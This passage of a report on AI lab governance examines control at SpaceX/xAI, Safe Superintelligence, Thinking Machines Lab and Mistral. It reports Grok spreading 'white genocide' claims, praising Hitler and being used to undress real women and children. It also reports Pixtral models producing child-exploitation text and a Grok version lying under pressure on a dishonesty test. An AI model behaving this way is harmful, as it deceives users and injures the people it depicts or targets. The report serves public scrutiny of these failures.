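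Institutional investors objected before the listing. In a letter to the company, the Council of Institutional Investors cited its long-standing principle of one share, one vote (CII, 2026). SpaceX argues that the rules on where to sue make the application of Texas law more consistent, but acknowledges that courts might not enforce all of them. However, a federal court has upheld a similar ownership threshold at another Texas company.

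### The failed merger with Tesla

In October 2026 Tesla and SpaceX each formed a special committee to consider a merger (Moon, 2026, *SpaceX and Tesla are exploring a possible merger*). The talks ended on December 7. Both companies attributed the failure to disagreement over price and other terms, according to filings quoted in Inquisitr's *Tesla shares fall 8.7% as Elon Musk's SpaceX merger talks end* (2026). Both committees have dissolved, and SpaceX is continuing on its own.

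If Musk wanted the deal, this is the best evidence so far that directors at his companies can refuse him something. However, the committees were negotiating over money for two groups of shareholders with opposing interests, and outsiders hold most of Tesla's votes. When a company decides whether to release a model, it has no such second party to negotiate with.

### All eleven co-founders have left

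Musk started xAI with eleven researchers and engineers, many of them from Google, DeepMind and OpenAI. Kyle Kosic went back to OpenAI in 2024, and Christian Szegedy left for a startup in early 2025. Igor Babuschkin, who had led much of the engineering, left in August 2025 to found an investment firm that would support AI safety research, among other things. Greg Yang stepped back in January 2026 because of Lyme disease.

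Most of the other co-founders left within weeks of the SpaceX merger. Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba announced their exits in February within about a day of each other. They praised the company and did not complain about safety. Toby Pohlen left that same month. The last four, Zihang Dai, Guodong Zhang, Manuel Kroiss and Ross Nordeen, were gone by the end of March, according to press reports. Musk said around then that xAI had not been built right the first time and that he was rebuilding it.

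The company also lost executives whose jobs include setting limits on a chief executive. Its finance chief, Mike Liberatore, left in 2025 after a few months. Its general counsel, Robert Keele, left that August after just over a year, citing his young children and differences in outlook with Musk.

Musk now runs the AI business as SpaceX's chief executive and chief technical officer. When the company listed, its only other executive officers were Shotwell and the finance chief, Bret Johnsen, so no executive officer was responsible for AI alone.

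### The adviser and the frameworks

When xAI introduced its team in July 2023, it named Dan Hendrycks as an adviser. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group. To protect his independence, he took a salary of one dollar and no shares in xAI, but the role gave him no formal power. He was still speaking publicly about xAI's safety testing in July 2025. It is unclear whether he remained an adviser after the merger with SpaceX.

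xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025. The draft applied only to future models that were not yet in development, and xAI promised a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline and published the final Risk Management Framework on August 20, six weeks after releasing Grok 4.

Unlike many such documents, the final version set numerical limits for release. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with biological weapons. It also had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test Hendrycks helped create, which checks whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise treats as true. Numbers make a framework easier to check, but the second limit was very lenient. One version of Grok 4.1 met it with a dishonesty rate of 49%, which xAI reported in November 2025.

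At the end of 2025, xAI published a successor, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, just before California's law began to require such a framework. In Europe, xAI signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice but not the chapters on transparency and copyright. It said other parts of the EU's rules would badly harm innovation and that the copyright terms went too far. SpaceX has continued to release models since the merger, including Grok 4.7 in September 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*).

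### The Grok incidents

In May 2025 Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an employee's unauthorized change to the chatbot's standing instructions. It promised to publish those instructions, review changes before they took effect and monitor Grok around the clock.

On July 8 Grok praised Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologized and said that an update had caused Grok to follow old instructions for 16 hours. Those instructions encouraged it to match the tone of users' posts and not to worry about giving offense. So the promised review had either not covered this change or not caught the problem.

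xAI launched Grok 4 the next day without a system card, the report on safety tests that other leading labs usually publish with a new model. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible", and an Anthropic researcher made a similar complaint. Both worked for competitors, and their own employers had sometimes published such reports late. Hendrycks replied that xAI had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. The company released its results in August, when outsiders could no longer use them to question the launch.

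The most harmful episode came at the turn of 2026, when users used Grok to digitally undress real women, and in some cases children, in photographs. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot, and authorities in Britain, the EU and California opened investigations. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors that Grok had made. xAI first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, then said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

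Outside raters have consistently given xAI low marks for safety. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Musk has helped fund, gave xAI a D in both its July and December 2025 safety indexes, in which the best companies earned a C+. SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates risk management, scored xAI at 18% in July 2025, against 35% for Anthropic. These scores depend heavily on what a company publishes, and both July ratings came before xAI's final framework.

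### Who could have stopped a release

In July 2025, probably only Musk could have done so. Hendrycks could only advise, staff could object but worked for Musk, and the final framework did not yet exist. In February 2026, The Verge quoted a former employee who called safety a "dead org" at xAI and another who said Musk was trying to make Grok more unhinged. Former employees may have grievances, but several members of the small safety team had also left in the preceding months.

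SpaceX's board has more formal authority today. If six of its eight directors wanted to delay a new Grok model and Musk did not, they could vote for the delay, but Musk could remove all six by signing a written consent, without calling a meeting. They could not fire him, because SpaceX's charter lets only the Class B holders remove him as chief executive, chairman or director. At Anthropic, four board votes would be enough to replace the chief executive.

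Concentrating power in this way can protect the public, but only when Musk himself sees the danger. He has warned about the dangers of AI for more than a decade, and if he decided to stop a release, no investor or director could overrule him. A founder with less control might give in to shareholders who wanted the revenue. But in the image-editing case, xAI tightened its limits only after a public outcry and pressure from regulators.

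## Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and Mistral AI: founder control and its limits

SpaceX had to disclose Musk's voting power in a prospectus. Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and Mistral AI are private and have no such duty, so most of what outsiders know about their governance comes from press reports and investors' announcements.

### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross, who had led AI projects at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI. In their founding statement, reproduced in Constellation Research's *Safe Superintelligence Inc. launches*, they promised that safety and progress would be "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". Sutskever told Bloomberg that the first product would be a safe superintelligence and that SSI would do nothing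 else until then, according to GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?*.

The founders did not explain what would keep the pressure out. Hetzner (2024) noted that they had not revealed whether SSI would cap its investors' profits, as OpenAI then did. In September 2024, Reuters reported that SSI had a regular for-profit structure. SSI has not disclosed its board or how its votes are divided. No known legal provision backs the promise, though one could exist. Outsiders can order a company's charter from the state, as AI Lab Watch did with Anthropic's, but nobody is known to have found such a provision in SSI's.

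So far the insulation has come from investors' patience and a lot of money.

| Date | Amount | Valuation | Investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $1 billion | $5 billion | Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia, DST Global, SV Angel |
| April 2025 | $2 billion | $32 billion | Greenoaks (lead), Alphabet, Nvidia |
| July 2026 | Undisclosed, reportedly about $5 billion | Undisclosed | Nvidia |

These rounds add up to about $8 billion, but even the total is uncertain. The data firm PitchBook counted $7 billion before Nvidia's latest investment, according to *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026) from the Chinese outlet 智东西.

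SSI still had no product or revenue when Nvidia invested in July. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that SSI said the money would let it expand its computing power tenfold within a year. Much of that money will probably go back to Nvidia to pay for chips. SSI had earlier relied mainly on chips from Google, whose parent Alphabet is also a shareholder, so both of its main chip suppliers own part of the company. NVIDIA (2026) says it invested after getting "rare access" to SSI's research.

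A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress toward a product. One of them, Gavin Baker of the Atreides fund, expected a first language model within days. The article also repeats rumors of a secret launch, so the pressure is plausible but not well established. Sutskever had already loosened the plan in November 2025, when he said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that SSI might release something earlier if superintelligence took a long time, or because people would benefit from seeing powerful AI at work. The second reason is a respectable safety argument, but selling a lesser model first would break the 2024 promise, and no one outside the company is known to have a right to object.

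SSI's founders were able to turn down a buyer in 2025, but this did not stop the buyer from hiring one of them. According to press reports, Meta tried to buy SSI, Sutskever refused, and Meta then recruited Gross, SSI's chief executive. Gross left on June 29. Days later Sutskever announced that he would take over as chief executive, with Levy as president. He wrote that the company was flattered by the interest of would-be buyers but wanted to see its work through.

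SSI's public safety commitment is similarly informal. The founders said they would advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, but they did not define a level of danger at which they would stop. SSI is not known to have published a safety framework, and it earns too little for California's law to require one.

### Thinking Machines Lab

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, announced Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. The encyclopedia article *Thinking Machines Lab* describes it as a public benefit corporation. The specific benefit named in its charter and the full membership of its board are not widely known.

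In July 2025 Thinking Machines Lab closed a seed round of about $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion, including the new money. Andreessen Horowitz led the round, and Bloomberg's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025) also named Accel and Conviction Partners. Fortune (2025) also listed Nvidia, AMD, Cisco, ServiceNow and the trading firm Jane Street as investors. Any vetoes or board seats the investors received are undisclosed.

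The Information reported in 2025 that Murati can outvote the rest of the board. Thinking Machines declined to comment, and no known filing confirms the report. The Next Web's *Thinking Machines is in talks to raise $6bn, The Information reports* (2026) still says she has the final say over major corporate decisions. Later accounts may all rest on the original report, so the exact terms of her control are uncertain.

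Murati reportedly has one more board vote than the number of other directors. If each of them has one vote, she has a majority on a board of any size, with 5 of 9 votes when there are four other directors and 11 of 21 when there are ten. Investors cannot remove her majority by adding seats, because each new director also gives her another vote.

Delaware allows this kind of weighting only if it is in the charter, so if Thinking Machines is a Delaware company, its charter would show whether Murati's vote is weighted this way. With that weighting, she would still owe fiduciary duties, and a court would look more closely at a deal in which she had a personal interest. But in a dispute over releasing a model, like the one imagined earlier at Anthropic, the other directors could not delay a launch she wanted, even if they all voted to.

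A weighted board vote is only useful while its holder remains a director, and shareholders elect directors. The founding team reportedly has protection in those elections because it holds supervoting shares with 100 votes each. If all other shares carry one vote, founders who together own 1% of the stock have slightly more than half the votes, and founders who own 10% have about 92%. But these votes belong to the whole team, so the other founders could in principle combine against Murati. It is not public whether founders who leave keep their extra votes.

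The venture investor Nnamdi Okike told Fortune (2025) that such an arrangement defeats the purpose of a board, since the other directors no longer have a real say in decisions such as when to sell the company. He expected it to remain rare because most investors would refuse it. But Murati's investors accepted it, probably because so many labs and funds wanted to back her team.

Most of her co-founders have since left.

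| Co-founder | Position in late 2026, or departure |
|---|---|
| Mira Murati | Chief executive |
| John Schulman | Chief scientist |
| Andrew Tulloch | Left for Meta in October 2025 |
| Barret Zoph | Left for OpenAI in January 2026, later moved to Google |
| Luke Metz | Left for OpenAI in January 2026 |
| Lilian Weng | Left in July 2026, then rejoined OpenAI |

Meta approached more than a dozen Thinking Machines researchers in 2025. According to Contrary Research, it reportedly offered Tulloch $1.5 billion over several years. A Meta spokesman called that description of the offer inaccurate and ridiculous. Tulloch initially stayed, and when he later left, the company said it was for personal reasons.

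Thinking Machines and OpenAI disagree about why Zoph, Thinking Machines' chief technology officer, left. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) cites a Core Memory report that Murati told staff she had dismissed him for "unethical conduct". Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's head of applications, wrote to her own staff that Zoph had told Murati on Monday he was thinking of leaving and that she fired him on Wednesday. Simo added that OpenAI did not share the concerns about his ethics, and said publicly that the hiring had been in progress for weeks. Both accounts could be partly true, and neither company has published evidence that would settle the dispute.

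The Decoder reports that Metz and another researcher, Sam Schoenholz, resigned by Slack message during a staff meeting. Two more people left the next day. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that the reasons were mostly financial, though some staff had also been frustrated by an unclear product direction. Weng, by contrast, stepped back because of her health, and OpenAI rehired her two days later, according to The Next Web. She had been a vice president for safety research at OpenAI, so Thinking Machines also lost its co-founder with the strongest safety background.

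Murati's votes could not prevent any of this, and the departures hurt her with investors. Late in 2025 the company sought funding at a valuation of at least $50 billion, but the talks failed. By September 2026 it was discussing a raise of $5 billion to $6 billion at a valuation of about $40 billion before the new money, with Nvidia supplying roughly half of the raise. In November, Стаценко's *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* still described the round as in preparation. An investor who cannot outvote Murati can still decline to invest, or offer less. Nvidia has particular leverage because it also supplies the hardware. Thinking Machines Lab (2026) announced in March that it would deploy at least a gigawatt of Nvidia systems.

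At its launch, Thinking Machines Lab promised to prevent misuse of its models, share safety practices with the industry and support outside alignment research by publishing code and data. These aims are general, and the company is not known to have published a safety framework with risk thresholds. Its biggest release decision so far was to publish the weights of its first model, described in Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026), in July 2026. Anyone can download and modify the model, so no later board could withdraw it.

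Inkling uses 41 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 45 trillion tokens, the small units of text and other data that models process. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token, which gives about 1.1 × 10^25 operations for the main training run. That is far below California's threshold but just above the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. If the estimate is right, European law constrains Murati's release decisions more than any known part of her company's governance.

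### Mistral AI

Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023. Mensch, the chief executive, came from DeepMind. Lample, the chief scientist, and Lacroix, the chief technology officer, came from Meta.

Mistral is a French simplified company (SAS), so it has to file its articles with a commercial register, where anyone can get a copy. Shareholders can keep their separate agreement private, and French startups commonly put vetoes and the rules for selling the company in that agreement. An outsider who read only the articles could therefore miss important investor rights.

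Press accounts generally describe the founders as in control, but the division of votes is not public. Bloomberg estimated in September 2025 that each founder owned at least 8%. If their stakes are close to that, the three together own about a quarter of the company, and any control they have must come from share classes or private agreements.

Mistral has a strategic committee, whose powers depend on those same documents. The best-documented seat belongs to ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines. ASML invested €1.3 billion in September 2025, leading a €1.7 billion round that valued Mistral at €11.7 billion. ASML announced that it had received about 11% of the company, counting shares Mistral might still issue under existing commitments, and a committee seat for its finance chief, Roger Dassen. It described the role as advisory, which suggests influence without a veto, although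 the announcement did not give the full terms of ASML's shares.

Other investors include Andreessen Horowitz, Lightspeed, General Catalyst, Nvidia and the French state investment bank Bpifrance. Andreessen Horowitz has listed its partner Anjney Midha as a member of Mistral's board. It is unclear whether "board" meant the strategic committee or a separate body.

Investors from outside the EU generally need French government approval to take control of a French company that develops critical technology, which includes AI, or to acquire more than 25% of its voting rights. The government could therefore block an American takeover of Mistral even if the founders wanted to sell. Mensch said in January 2025 that Mistral was not for sale and that it planned to list on the stock market.

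#### Cédric O and the AI Act

Mistral has also influenced the rules that apply to it. Cédric O, France's junior minister for digital affairs until May 2022, became a consultant and then joined Mistral in 2023 as a "co-founding adviser" and shareholder. The magazine *Capital* reported that he had paid about €176 for shares worth some €23 million on paper by the end of 2023.

In June 2023 O helped organize an open letter in which more than 150 European executives warned that the draft AI Act would damage Europe's competitiveness. He later said the law could kill Mistral. That November France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of general-purpose models follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules, which was close to what Mistral wanted.

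Critics, including the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and members of the French Senate, saw a conflict of interest. France's ethics authority for public officials had barred O from lobbying his former government colleagues for three years. In September 2023, however, the government appointed him and Mensch to its committee on generative AI, which allowed him to advise those colleagues officially. Thierry Breton, the European commissioner in charge of the law, said that companies such as Mistral were defending their business and not the general interest.

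O denied any conflict. He said he had respected the authority's conditions, and he defended his position as a way for Europe to avoid depending on American technology. He may well have believed this, and the French government had its own reasons for wanting a national AI champion, so it is hard to say how much difference he made. But a shareholder with millions of euros at stake was a poor choice for an official advisory committee, even if he broke no rule. The lobbying only partly succeeded. The final law exempted open models from some of the lighter duties but kept binding duties for the largest models.

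#### The Microsoft partnership

On February 26, 2024, less than a month after EU member states approved the final text of the AI Act, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. Microsoft would offer Mistral's models through its Azure cloud service and supply computing power. It also invested €15 million, which would convert into shares at Mistral's next funding round. At that round's valuation of €5.8 billion, the investment would buy roughly 0.3% of the company.

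The timing angered several members of the European Parliament, who had been told for months that lighter rules would help Europe compete with large American companies. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green who had worked on the law, said regulators had been manipulated. Mistral's case for its independence was stronger than this criticism suggests, since the stake was tiny and the company also sold its models through other cloud providers.

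The European Commission said it would analyze Microsoft's agreement with Mistral as part of a wider look at deals between large technology companies and AI developers, but it is not known to have opened a formal investigation. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority asked for comments in April 2024 and decided on May 17 that the partnership did not qualify for investigation under its merger rules, because Microsoft had not gained enough influence over Mistral's commercial policy. The decision concerned competition, so it does not show whether a cloud supplier could affect choices about safety.

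#### Safety commitments

Mistral has signed more safety commitments than SSI or Thinking Machines Lab, but its record of keeping them is mixed. In April 2024 it and other AI companies adopted principles from the child-safety nonprofit Thorn, which include keeping child sexual abuse material out of training data. A year later the security firm Enkrypt AI reported that two of Mistral's Pixtral models were about 60 times as likely as leading competitors to produce text that sexually exploited children. Enkrypt sells protection against such failures, so it had an interest in finding them. Mistral said it had a zero-tolerance policy on child safety and would examine the results.

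At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, Mistral and 15 other companies, including Anthropic and xAI, agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its severe risks below limits they had set. Mistral did not publish a framework in time, but nobody could penalize it because the commitments were voluntary.

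The EU's code of practice, which Mistral signed in July 2025, has more force because the AI Act's binding duties back it. That same month, Mensch and the head of ASML joined other European executives in asking the EU to postpone key parts of the Act for two years.
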